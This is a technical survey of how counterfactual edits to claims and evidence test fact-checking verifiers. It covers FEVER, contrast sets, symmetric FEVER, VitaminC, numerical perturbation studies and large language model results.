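# How well large language models handle counterfactual edits to claims and evidence in automated fact-checking

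## What a counterfactual edit to a claim or its evidence tests

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim agrees with the available evidence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and, in some systems, a written justification. Claim detection picks out the sentences worth checking. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on how specific it is and how much harm it could do if false, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). Evidence retrieval then searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to the claim. A model called the verifier reads the claim with those passages and returns a verdict. The verifier is now often a large language model, a program trained on a large amount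 of text to continue the text it receives.

A counterfactual edit is a small, deliberate change to the claim or the evidence, made to test whether the model still reaches the correct verdict. For example, the verdict should change if the year in a claim is replaced with one the evidence contradicts, but not if only the wording changes.

The standard dataset for verdicts is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which contains 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short claims from sentences in the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims by rephrasing or negating them, replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more specific or more general. In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, whereas some other datasets use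 only true and false. They also marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. FEVER is still in use. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) takes 193 of its 293 main test claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0.

A FEVER verdict describes the relation between a claim and its evidence. Annotators had to consider whether the selected sentences alone gave them stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, and Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because Wikipedia is only one source. In one of their examples, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. The guidelines label this pair NOT ENOUGH INFO rather than REFUTES, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators must not use their own knowledge of the world.

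Researchers in language processing call this relation textual entailment, or natural language inference. A text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. If the evidence is the text and the claim is the hypothesis, then entailment, contradiction and neutrality correspond to the three FEVER verdicts. A fact-checking system also has to find the evidence, which an entailment test supplies. In 2018 finding it was the hard part. The FEVER team's baseline labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly when it retrieved its own evidence. Given the right sentences, its entailment component reached 80.82% or 88.00% on the development set, depending on how the team simulated evidence for the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. Counterfactual tests of a verifier therefore usually supply the evidence, so that a failed search can't cause a wrong verdict.

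### One claim, five edits

Each edit below starts from the same invented example, which pairs the claim "The Marlen Bridge opened in 1932" with one sentence of evidence, "The Marlen Bridge opened to traffic in 1932". The correct verdict before any edit is SUPPORTS.

| Edit | Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number in the claim | The Marlen Bridge opened in 1937. | The Marlen Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | REFUTES |
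| Same change in the evidence | The Marlen Bridge opened in 1932. | The Marlen Bridge opened to traffic in 1937. | REFUTES |
| Paraphrase | Traffic first crossed the Marlen Bridge in 1932. | The Marlen Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | SUPPORTS |
| Negation | The Marlen Bridge did not open in 1932. | The Marlen Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | REFUTES |
| Removal of the decisive sentence | The Marlen Bridge opened in 1932. | None, or only an idle remark about the bridge's stone arches. | NOT ENOUGH INFO |

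An edit is label-flipping if it changes the correct verdict and label-preserving if it does not. The paraphrase is the only label-preserving edit in the table.

The example uses a year because a bridge opens only once, so if it opened in 1932, it did not open in 1937. Changing a count may not make a claim false. The FEVER guidelines note that someone who won five Academy Awards also won three, so a supported claim stays supported when its "five" becomes "three". A false claim also stays false if its wrong number is replaced with another wrong number. Whoever makes the edits therefore has to work out the new label case by case, and can get it wrong.

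*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) gives an example from real data. The original claim puts the US unemployment rate in February 2020 at 3.5%, and the evidence quotes the same figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Changing "3.5%" in the claim to "six percent" makes it false, but a language model with no special training for the task still returned TRUE. Changing it to "three and a half percent" would have been a label-preserving edit, and TRUE would have been right.

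A verifier can fail such tests in two opposite ways. It can return SUPPORTS for both 1932 and 1937, even though the edit changed the claim's meaning. Or it can return SUPPORTS for "opened" and a different verdict for "traffic first crossed", even though only the wording changed. Both kinds of edit are needed. A verifier that answered SUPPORTS to everything would pass every paraphrase test on a supported claim, and on a dataset with two labels, a verifier that switched its verdict after any change to the text could pass every label-flipping test.

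### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

The method comes from two papers on language processing in general. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to revise texts so that a different label applied, with no unnecessary changes. Some of the texts came from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Workers edited either the hypothesis, which corresponds to the claim in fact-checking, or the premise, which corresponds to the evidence, and left the other unchanged. Other workers checked the resulting labels. The revisions include changing numbers, adding or removing negations, and removing details from the evidence. For example, one premise described a girl with a tennis ball in her left pocket. When a worker deleted the mention of the pocket, the label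 for the hypothesis that she has a ball in her pocket changed from entailed to neutral.

In causal terms, a pattern is spurious if changing it would not change which label applies, however well it predicts the label in the data. When people edit only what the new label requires, they leave the spurious patterns in place, so those patterns appear under both the old label and the new one.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a sample of items within a small distance of a test item, typically chosen so that their correct labels differ from the test item's label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. The researchers left the meaning of "small distance" to expert judgement and recommended that a dataset's own creators write the edits without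 a model in the loop, so that the edits are not tailored only to one model's quirks.

Researchers use the terms for these tests in different ways. An adversarial example, as Gardner and colleagues use the term, is nearly the reverse of a contrast set, because the model's answer changes although the correct label does not. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on explaining models, where a counterfactual is the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. A test of fact-checking has to start from the correct label, since the model's prediction is what is being tested.

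### Scoring items and scoring pairs

Ordinary accuracy, the share of items a verifier gets right when each is scored separately, can hide a complete failure to react to meaning. An ordinary test set may contain a claim only once, with one piece of evidence and one label, so the verifier is never tested on the same claim with evidence that calls for a different answer. If the claims tend to give away their labels, a verifier that ignores the evidence will still score well.

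The remedy is to test on contrastive pairs, each made of two nearly identical claim-evidence pairs with different correct verdicts. Pair accuracy is then the share of contrastive pairs in which the verifier gets both members right. Suppose the claim in both members is that the Marlen Bridge opened in 1932, but the evidence gives 1932 in one and 1937 in the other. A claim-only model, which receives no evidence, gets the same input for both members, so it returns the same verdict. If it answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES, it gets exactly one member right. Over many such pairs, it gets 50% of items and 0% of pairs right. Guessing at random between the two labels also gets 50% of items right, but 25% of pairs, so pair accuracy distinguishes two verifiers with the same item accuracy.

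The drop is milder for a verifier that uses the evidence. If it gets each item right with probability 0.8, independently of the other member, it gets both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Real errors are seldom independent, but item accuracy still limits the possible range of pair accuracy. Let *p* be the share of pairs with both members right and *h* the share with exactly one right. Item accuracy is then *a* = *p* + *h*/2. Since *p* + *h* cannot exceed 1, *p* must lie between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. A verifier that gets 80% of items right therefore gets between 60% and 80% of pairs right. Pair accuracy is lowest when the verifier gets exactly one member right in every pair it fails, as happens when it gives both members the same verdict.

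*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of this kind from a contest on scientific claims. Each claim appears with the original table or figure from its paper and, in most cases, again with a minimally altered copy. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.5 on macro-F1, an average over the labels that is roughly comparable to accuracy here, but judged both members correctly in only 45.2% of pairs. If its accuracy on single items were 71.5%, it would get at least 43% of pairs right, and about 51% if its errors on the two members were independent. Its score was close to the minimum, so in most of the pairs it got wrong, it probably failed to tell the two members apart.

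Contestants can raise pair accuracy by exploiting how the pairs are built. In the contest, both members of a pair have the same claim text, so contestants can match them up, and by design one is supported and the other refuted. Bao and colleagues labeled whichever member their models scored higher as Supported, which the rules allowed. This raised pair accuracy from 72.2% to 93.5% without any further analysis of the evidence. A working fact-checker has one claim and no altered counterpart to compare it with, so 72.2% is the better guide to performance in practice.

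What a pair tests also depends on whether the claim or the evidence stays fixed. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test on whole novels, readers write a true and a false claim about the same event in a book, and a model must judge both correctly. Here the claim varies while the evidence stays fixed. A claim-only model can score above 0% on such pairs because it receives two different inputs. If false claims have a recognisable style, it can judge both correctly without the book's text.

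To check whether edited items are simply harder, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their ten datasets. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points from original to edited items, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The models' scores fell further on consistency, which requires getting every item in a set right. On a task of judging sentences about pairs of photographs, the model got 76.4% of the original items right but only 30.1% of the whole sets. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal that a model goes wrong near a test item but cannot confirm that the model is right there, because nobody can write and label every possible variation of the item.

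### What can take the place of the evidence

A verifier that ignores the evidence may base its verdict on a surface cue or on parametric knowledge. A surface cue is a word or pattern that correlates with a label in the data but has no bearing on whether the evidence supports the claim. Parametric knowledge is what a model retains from training, as opposed to the information in the supplied evidence.

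Models can predict many fact-checking verdicts from the claim alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a claim-only model on FEVER that got 61.7% of verdicts right, where always giving the same answer would get 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports nearly the same figure, 61.50%, against 88.93% for a model that also sees the evidence. Without the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, the two figures are 79.09% and 92.24%, so seeing the evidence added only about 13 points. Much of this comes from how people wrote the claims. During trials, the FEVER team found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and redesigned the interface to discourage it. Negative phrasing was still correlated with the REFUTES label in the finished data.

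Parametric knowledge is harder to isolate. Schuster and colleagues considered it as a second explanation for their claim-only result and judged that it was not the main one, but they were working with 2019 models. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims. In its tests on 141 claims, the language model made 5 serious errors with retrieved evidence and 20 without. The paper attributes this to the model giving confident and often wrong answers about state traffic law when it relies on its own knowledge.

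The five edits differ in what they can expose. A correct verdict after the number in the claim is changed is weak evidence that the model read the evidence. If the bridge were real and famous, a model that remembered its opening year could reject 1937 without looking at the evidence. The negation in the table is a weaker test still, because a verifier that has only learned to answer REFUTES whenever it sees "did not" gets the right verdict. Detecting reliance on that cue requires a negated claim that the evidence supports, such as "The Marlen Bridge did not open in 1937". Verifiers do make errors on such claims. With a prompt that asked for the verdict directly, 10 of the 13 serious errors in *CLAIMGATE* were true claims called false, mostly claims with wording like "can't" or "don't need". Reliance on a cue could produce that pattern, but so could difficulty with double negatives, which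 is how the paper treats it. A paraphrase can also expose reliance on a cue, by removing the cue word while keeping the meaning.

Editing the evidence is the stronger test because the claim, and every cue in it, stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis. It was right on 69.0% of the original SNLI pairs but on only 15.4% of the pairs with a revised premise, far below the 34.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. They had paired each hypothesis with two new premises, one for each label it did not originally have. The model gave the same answer for both, so it was wrong on both if it had originally been right, and right on one of the two if it had originally been wrong. Its expected accuracy on the revised pairs was therefore (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5%.

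Editing the evidence also exposes reliance on parametric knowledge, since what a model retains about the bridge from training stays the same when the sentence changes. This test assumes that the verdict should follow the supplied evidence even when that evidence is false, which is open to dispute. The usual account of the task avoids the problem by assuming, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) puts it, that evidence documents are factual. A tester can distinguish reliance on parametric knowledge from reliance on a cue by varying the subject. No model has retained anything about an invented bridge, so a verifier that still answers SUPPORTS after the edit is using a cue or misreading the sentence. If it fails only on well-known facts, parametric knowledge is the likelier cause.

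Removing the decisive sentence from the evidence tests whether a verifier's verdict depends on that sentence, without introducing false statements. The correct verdict becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO, even if the fact is well known. A verifier that still returns SUPPORTS did not need the sentence, but removal alone cannot show whether it relied on the claim's wording or on knowledge from training.

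## The first paired tests: symmetric FEVER and VitaminC

The claim-only result on FEVER led to the first balanced test set for fact-checking. Schuster and colleagues got 61.7% of verdicts right from the claims alone. NSMN, the leading system in a competition held on FEVER, was also given the evidence and got 69.7%, only 8 points more. One of the baselines from the original FEVER paper was given the evidence too but got 52.1%, less than the claim-only model.

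The claim-only model was a version of BERT, a language model trained partly on Wikipedia, so it could already have known some of the facts. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues tested an older classifier, InferSent, whose only outside knowledge comes from its word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. InferSent got 57.3% of verdicts right with vectors learned from a large collection of text and 54.1% with random vectors, so the knowledge in the vectors added about 3 points. The version with random vectors learned only from the training claims and their labels, yet it scored 21 points above the 33.3% baseline. BERT scored 4 points higher than InferSent did with learned vectors, but the experiment does not show how much of that difference came from remembered Wikipedia text.

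### Finding the telltale phrases

To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked every pair of adjacent words in the claims by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Here *w* is the word pair and *l* is a label. The first factor, *p*(*w*, *l*), is the share of all word pairs in the dataset that are *w* in a claim labelled *l*, so it gives more weight to frequent pairs. The logarithm compares how often claims with *w* have label *l* with how often claims in general do. It is zero if the pair carries no information about the label.

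In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in REFUTES claims. Only 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims have that label, so *p*(REFUTES) is about 0.205. The ratio is 0.83/0.205 ≈ 4.05, and its natural logarithm is about 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478 for "did not" and REFUTES, which implies that *p*(*w*, *l*) is about 0.00106. This means that roughly one in every 950 word pairs is a "did not" in a refuted claim.

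The phrase "yet to" is a more reliable sign of REFUTES than "did not", at 90%, but its LMI is only 0.000721 because it occurs less than half as often. Ranking by *p*(*l* | *w*) alone would put "yet to" above "did not", and would put any phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, above both, even though a model can't gain much from such a rare cue.

Most of the top ten phrases for REFUTES are negations, such as "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", and they predict the label about as well in the development set as in the training set. The cues for SUPPORTS, such as "at least" and "person who", are less obvious and less predictive in the development set. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the thousand highest-ranked phrases could reveal the label of 34.3% of the REFUTES claims in the development set, 32.8% of the SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

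Labels are much harder to predict from the claim alone when nobody wrote the claims to be false. *AmbiFC* (2021) applies the same analysis to a dataset derived from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. A BERT model given only the claims classified 71.7% of the supported and refuted ones correctly, compared with 68.6% for always choosing the more common label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* also attributes FEVER's bias to its synthetic claims.

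### Turning one pair into four

Schuster and colleagues could not remove the cues from FEVER without rewriting it, so they built a test set in which the cues predict nothing. They started from a claim and its evidence, and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence about a contrary fact. The new claim stands in the same relation to the new evidence as the old claim does to the old evidence. Crossing the two gives two more pairs with the opposite label. One of their examples starts from a supported claim about the actor Tim Roth:

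| | Original evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | New evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: Roth is an English actor | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| New claim: Roth is an American actor | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any word in a claim, including "not", therefore appears with the label SUPPORTS exactly half the time.

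The researchers did this by hand for 99 SUPPORTS and 140 REFUTES pairs, which made 956 pairs in all. They left out NOT ENOUGH INFO because those pairs are easy to generate. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs from scratch and agreed with the dataset's labels in 94% of cases.

Schuster and colleagues tested NSMN, BERT and ESIM (an older network for comparing sentences), all trained on FEVER. The table gives their percentage accuracy on SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs, with and without the reweighting described below.

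| Verifier | FEVER development set | Symmetric pairs | FEVER, reweighted | Symmetric pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

The verifiers lost between 23 and 28 points. Whether that puts them close to a model that ignores the evidence depends on which pairs are counted. A claim-only model that always answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES gets half of the grid's four cells right. But Schuster and colleagues list these scores as results on generated pairs, which may exclude the original cell. If so, a claim-only model that judged the original correctly gets only one of the other three cells right, or 33%. On that reading, scores near 58% indicate that the verifiers used the evidence a fair amount, though far less than the FEVER scores suggested.

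Schuster and colleagues reweighted the existing training examples because writing a balanced training set would have been too expensive. Each example *i* counts 1 + α<sub>*i*</sub> times, where α<sub>*i*</sub> is positive. They defined a phrase's bias as the largest weighted share that any one label has among the claims containing the phrase. They then chose the weights that minimized the sum of these biases, with a penalty on large weights. Supported claims that contain "did not", for example, count for more. After reweighting, the share of REFUTES among "did not" claims fell from 0.83 to 0.35, close to the one third expected with three labels.

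Reweighting recovered little of the loss. BERT regained 3.3 of the 28 points it had lost, and ESIM regained 3.4 of 25. Both also got worse on FEVER itself, as one would expect if they had been exploiting cues that its development set shares. However, the drop on FEVER may have been partly chance. In five-run averages that Schuster and colleagues later published with their code, reweighting raised BERT from 57.46% to 61.62% on the symmetric pairs and left its FEVER score unchanged at about 86%. Later training methods scored higher on the symmetric pairs, up to 66.25% for a method from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), as listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

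The symmetric set has its own weakness. In the Tim Roth grid, the right verdict is SUPPORTS whenever the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence, so a verifier could get every verdict right by matching words, without understanding either sentence. Balancing the claims removes cues in the claim alone, but not cues from the overlap between claim and evidence.

The pairing can also distort results if researchers overlook it. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines 316 claims from the set and finds negation words in only 22. Most twins differ by a noun or a date, such as 1971 against 1991. The paper tests classifiers that work from a language model's internal representations, using five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. When one twin is tested, the other is in the training data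 four times in five. A classifier that relies on the claim's wording then gives the tested twin the label it learned for the other, which is wrong. The score on claims with a twin was about 0.25 lower than on claims without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### VitaminC: pairs from Wikipedia's own edits

The 2019 paper had already suggested a source of natural pairs. One of its examples is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019. A verifier that reads her Wikipedia page should have changed its verdict when the page changed. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built the VitaminC dataset on this idea in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*.

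VitaminC draws on about 200 million revisions to English Wikipedia. These come from the 5,000 most-viewed articles, the articles they referred to, every article used in FEVER and all articles on COVID-19, which were added in May 2020. Most revisions only fix grammar, wording or links, so a classifier picked out the edited sentences most likely to involve a change of fact. Annotators reviewed 304,671 of these and judged that 107,056, or 35%, changed a fact.

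For each of these edits, the annotators, who were 70 English speakers, wrote two claims where possible. The sentence before the edit supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the sentence after the edit does the opposite. If the two versions did not contradict each other outright, the label NOT ENOUGH INFO was used instead of REFUTES. If an edit only added or removed information, the annotators wrote a single claim. This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs.

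One revision changes the worldwide sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million units (66.8% of the company's hybrid sales) to 5.264 million (65.4%).

| | Before the edit: 4.7 million, 66.8% | After the edit: 5.264 million, 65.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: under 5 million units, over 65.5% of sales | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| Claim 2: over 5 million units, under 65.5% of sales | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

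This is the same grid as in symmetric FEVER, but matching words is no longer enough to label the pairs correctly. Neither "5 million" nor "65.5%" appears in the evidence, so the verifier has to compare the numbers. Annotators were told to avoid copying exact phrases and values for this reason. In the finished dataset, supported claims share only slightly more words with their evidence than refuted claims do.

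Wikipedia's edits cover a narrow range of facts. In a sample of 100 real claims, 48% were about quantities, and about 15% of all real claims concern COVID-19. Schuster and colleagues therefore added 163,180 synthetic pairs. Annotators took a false claim from FEVER, edited its evidence to support it, and then wrote a new claim that the original evidence supported and the edited evidence refuted. They did the reverse for true claims. These pairs are mostly about people and other named things, and bring the total to nearly 489,000.

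In the synthetic part, every claim has one supporting and one refuting sentence, so no claim-only model can beat guessing. The real part is less balanced because some claims have a neutral sentence instead of a refuting one. A claim-only classifier trained on the real part got 50%, the same as always answering SUPPORTS.

### What training on VitaminC changed

Schuster and colleagues trained two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on different datasets and compared them. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. "Adversarial" means claims contestants wrote to defeat FEVER-trained systems, and ANLI is a set of inference items people wrote to fool models. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when the verifier received contrasting evidence. All other figures are accuracy in percent.

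| Model and training data | Real revisions | Synthetic revisions | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | ANLI | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, FEVER | 54.8 | 79.2 | 95.1 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 32.9 | 55.5 |
| ALBERT-base, MNLI | 44.9 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 49.6 | 30.6 | 56.7 |
| ALBERT-base, VitaminC | 86.2 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 71.4 | 37.3 | 84.1 |
| ALBERT-base, VitaminC + FEVER | 86.3 | 91.1 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 38.5 | 85.9 |
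| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER | 58.6 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, MNLI | 49.3 | 74.6 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 53.5 | 36.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, VitaminC | 88.6 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 94.8 | 82.5 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, VitaminC + FEVER | 88.9 | 94.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 40.3 | 90.9 |

The first column shows the weakness of FEVER as training data most clearly. About 50.2% of the real test pairs are labeled SUPPORTS, so a verifier that always gave that answer would score within 5 points of the smaller FEVER-trained model, which got 95.1% on FEVER. The same model got 79.2% on the synthetic pairs. Numbers may partly explain the difference, since nearly half of the real claims are about quantities, compared with 9% of the synthetic ones.

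The paper's two headline gains come from the larger model. Its accuracy on adversarial fact verification rose by 10 points, from 72.6% with FEVER to 82.5% with VitaminC. Its accuracy on adversarial inference rose by 6 points, from 36.4% with MNLI to 42.7% with VitaminC, but the 36.4% is only slightly better than guessing among ANLI's three labels, which would get about 33%. Training on VitaminC alone lowered accuracy on FEVER by about 20 points, but adding FEVER's examples restored nearly all of them.

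The share of flipped verdicts rose from 56% to 86% when the smaller model trained on both datasets instead of FEVER alone. The FEVER-trained model therefore kept its verdict 44% of the time when the evidence changed. This measure is looser than pair accuracy, because a verifier that gets both members of a pair wrong has also flipped its verdict.

Better pre-trained models also depended less on the cues in FEVER, even without balanced training data. In the same experiments, a FEVER-trained BERT scored 73.6% on the symmetric test, while the two ALBERT models scored 81.2% and 87.1%. These scores are not comparable with the 58.3% from 2019 because they come from a later version of the test with additional cases.

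### Whether classifiers still use such cues

LMI measures a correlation in the data, so a phrase can have a high LMI without affecting a trained model's verdicts. A drop in accuracy on balanced pairs also does not identify which cue caused it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests individual cues directly in classifiers trained on MNLI, where the premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim.

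Their procedure starts with a language model that reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, for example true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". The procedure generated 625 candidates and removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. It then kept 10 that had a statistically significant link with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

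The next step is a label-preserving edit, in which GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The pattern's code is used to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the relation. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls consistently across many such edits, the classifier was using the pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

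BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns, and RoBERTa, a model of the same design with more pre-training, relied on 6. The results were the same in three training runs. Word overlap had the largest effect. When an edit removed the overlap between sentences that had shared more than two words, the probability of entailment fell by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points, so the cue that Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER's claims also influences classifiers trained on a different dataset.

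The pattern with the strongest correlation was a premise containing "always", "all" or "every" combined with a hypothesis containing "never", "none" or "no". It multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by 10, but the test did not show that either classifier relied on it. Three other patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. So the strength of a pattern's correlation in the data is a poor guide to whether a given model uses it.

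Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. The best method raised BERT's score on HANS, a test in which word overlap points to the wrong answer, by 12.58 points to 64.99%. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained about 4 points.

These results suggest that small trained classifiers still take the shortcuts that symmetric FEVER was built to block, but they are less informative about fact-checking with current language models. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and neither was doing fact verification here. Both also learned their cues from thousands of labelled examples, which a prompted model does not need. The effect sizes are also upper limits, because an edit often removed several patterns at once.

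### Large language models on the two datasets

The VitaminC paper by Schuster and colleagues included a first test of a large language model. They gave GPT-3 six worked examples in the prompt and then 17 claim-evidence pairs, some altered to probe its behaviour. GPT-3 got 7 right, while their own VitaminC-trained classifiers got all 17. In one series, the claim was that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon. GPT-3 correctly called the claim false when the evidence gave a population of 91,757, but still called it false when the evidence gave 86,205. With the lower figure as evidence, it accepted the claim only after the researchers had rewritten it to contain the number 86,205. This looks like word matching, though Schuster and colleagues call the test exploratory, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

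Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four recent language models on VitaminC-Mixed, a harder version of the task. Each claim's evidence includes both a supporting and a refuting sentence, and the correct verdict is a fourth label, CONFLICTING. The prompt described this label in detail, told the models not to choose a side, and gave three examples of the label in use. The models still answered SUPPORTS or REFUTES for 24% to 38% of the claims. Three of the four gave one of those two verdicts even more often when the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient to settle the claim.

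Models can wrongly pick a side even when they are able to recognise the contradiction. Xu asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, using claims from VitaminC-Mixed and a set of real-world claims. The two models whose answers met Xu's validity checks recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side. Xu suggests that training may reward confident guesses over admitting uncertainty, but did not test this. Such a reward would not explain why a model favours one of the two sentences over the other, which could depend on their order, their wording or what the model learned about the subject in training.

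Symmetric FEVER has also become a benchmark for prompting methods. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among seven datasets used to test a method that samples many short lines of reasoning and selects the answer with the largest estimated causal effect. The paper lists the dataset as "FEVER", so a language model's score under that name may refer to either the original FEVER or the symmetric version. The next section covers a 2026 test on VitaminC's numerical revisions, along with other experiments on changed numbers.

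Memory complicates these tests more for large language models than it did for the classifiers of 2019. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, without fine-tuning it on fact-checking data. The model got 75.3% of FEVER verdicts right from the claim alone and 89.3% with the evidence. Since it hadn't been trained to predict FEVER's labels, its claim-only score is more likely to reflect knowledge of the facts than reliance on phrases like "did not", although a general tendency to label negative statements false could have helped. On FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses tables as evidence, it got only 54.9% right without evidence and 78.2% with it.

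Both paired datasets can distinguish a verifier that uses the evidence from one that relies on the claim's wording, but they are much less able to show whether a verifier is relying on wording or on memorized facts. For example, a model that has learned that Prius sales passed 5 million will reject the claim of "under 5 million" whichever version of the evidence sentence it receives. A model that has learned to associate the phrase "under 5 million" with false claims will do the same.

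Real revisions make it harder to tell whether a model is using the evidence or its memory, because a model trained on a later copy of Wikipedia has probably seen the revised sentence. It could judge that sentence correctly either way, and only the outdated version conflicts with what it remembers. The synthetic evidence is more useful here, since a model would not have learned from any ordinary source that Tim Roth is American. A model that relies on memory should do worse with the altered sentence than with the true one, but the published VitaminC scores combine the two.

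## Changed numbers: NumPert and a 2026 follow-up

Numerical claims are harder for language models to verify than other claims, according to studies cited in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the plan for the latest round of a fact-checking competition. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited the numbers in real claims and tested ten models on the edited claims.

The claims come from QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Aarnes and Setty removed the summaries from the evidence so that a model could not take the verdict from them. They also dropped the claims labelled "Conflicting", which left 260 true claims and 604 false ones. The evidence has a median length of about 535 words, much longer than VitaminC's single sentences.

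Software located the numbers, scripts edited them, and Aarnes and Setty checked the results by hand and discarded the invalid ones. Three of the six edits have both a label-preserving and a label-flipping version, and the other three only flip the label. The last column gives the number of true claims that each edit could turn false.

| Edit | Label-preserving example | Label-flipping example | True claims |
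|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | "12" → "twelve" | "12" → "fifteen" | 213 |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" → "about 1000 dollars" | "1,025 dollars" → "about 1200 dollars" | 170 |
| Range | "25 percent" → "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" → "between 30 and 40 percent" | 188 |
| Random replacement | – | "100,000" → "423,823" | 213 |
| Masking | – | "90,000" → "######" | 213 |
| Negative number | – | "4%" → "-4%" | 51 |

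Some changes are smaller than these examples suggest. The label-flipping numeration script raises the number by 10% and writes it in words. For a false approximation, the script multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and then rounds it.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

A true claim stays TRUE if its new number agrees with the evidence and becomes FALSE if it does not. A false claim stays FALSE after any edit. Aarnes and Setty did not try to make false claims true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting its number may not be enough.

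The correct answer after every label-flipping edit is therefore FALSE. The reported drop is the share of unedited true claims that a model accepts, minus the share of edited ones that it rejects. A verifier that always answered TRUE would drop by 100 points, and one that always answered FALSE would gain 100. GPT-5, for example, accepted 76% of the unedited true claims and rejected 92% of the claims edited to include a wrong range, a gain of 16 points. The edit did not make the claims easier, and a general tendency to answer FALSE could produce the same gain.

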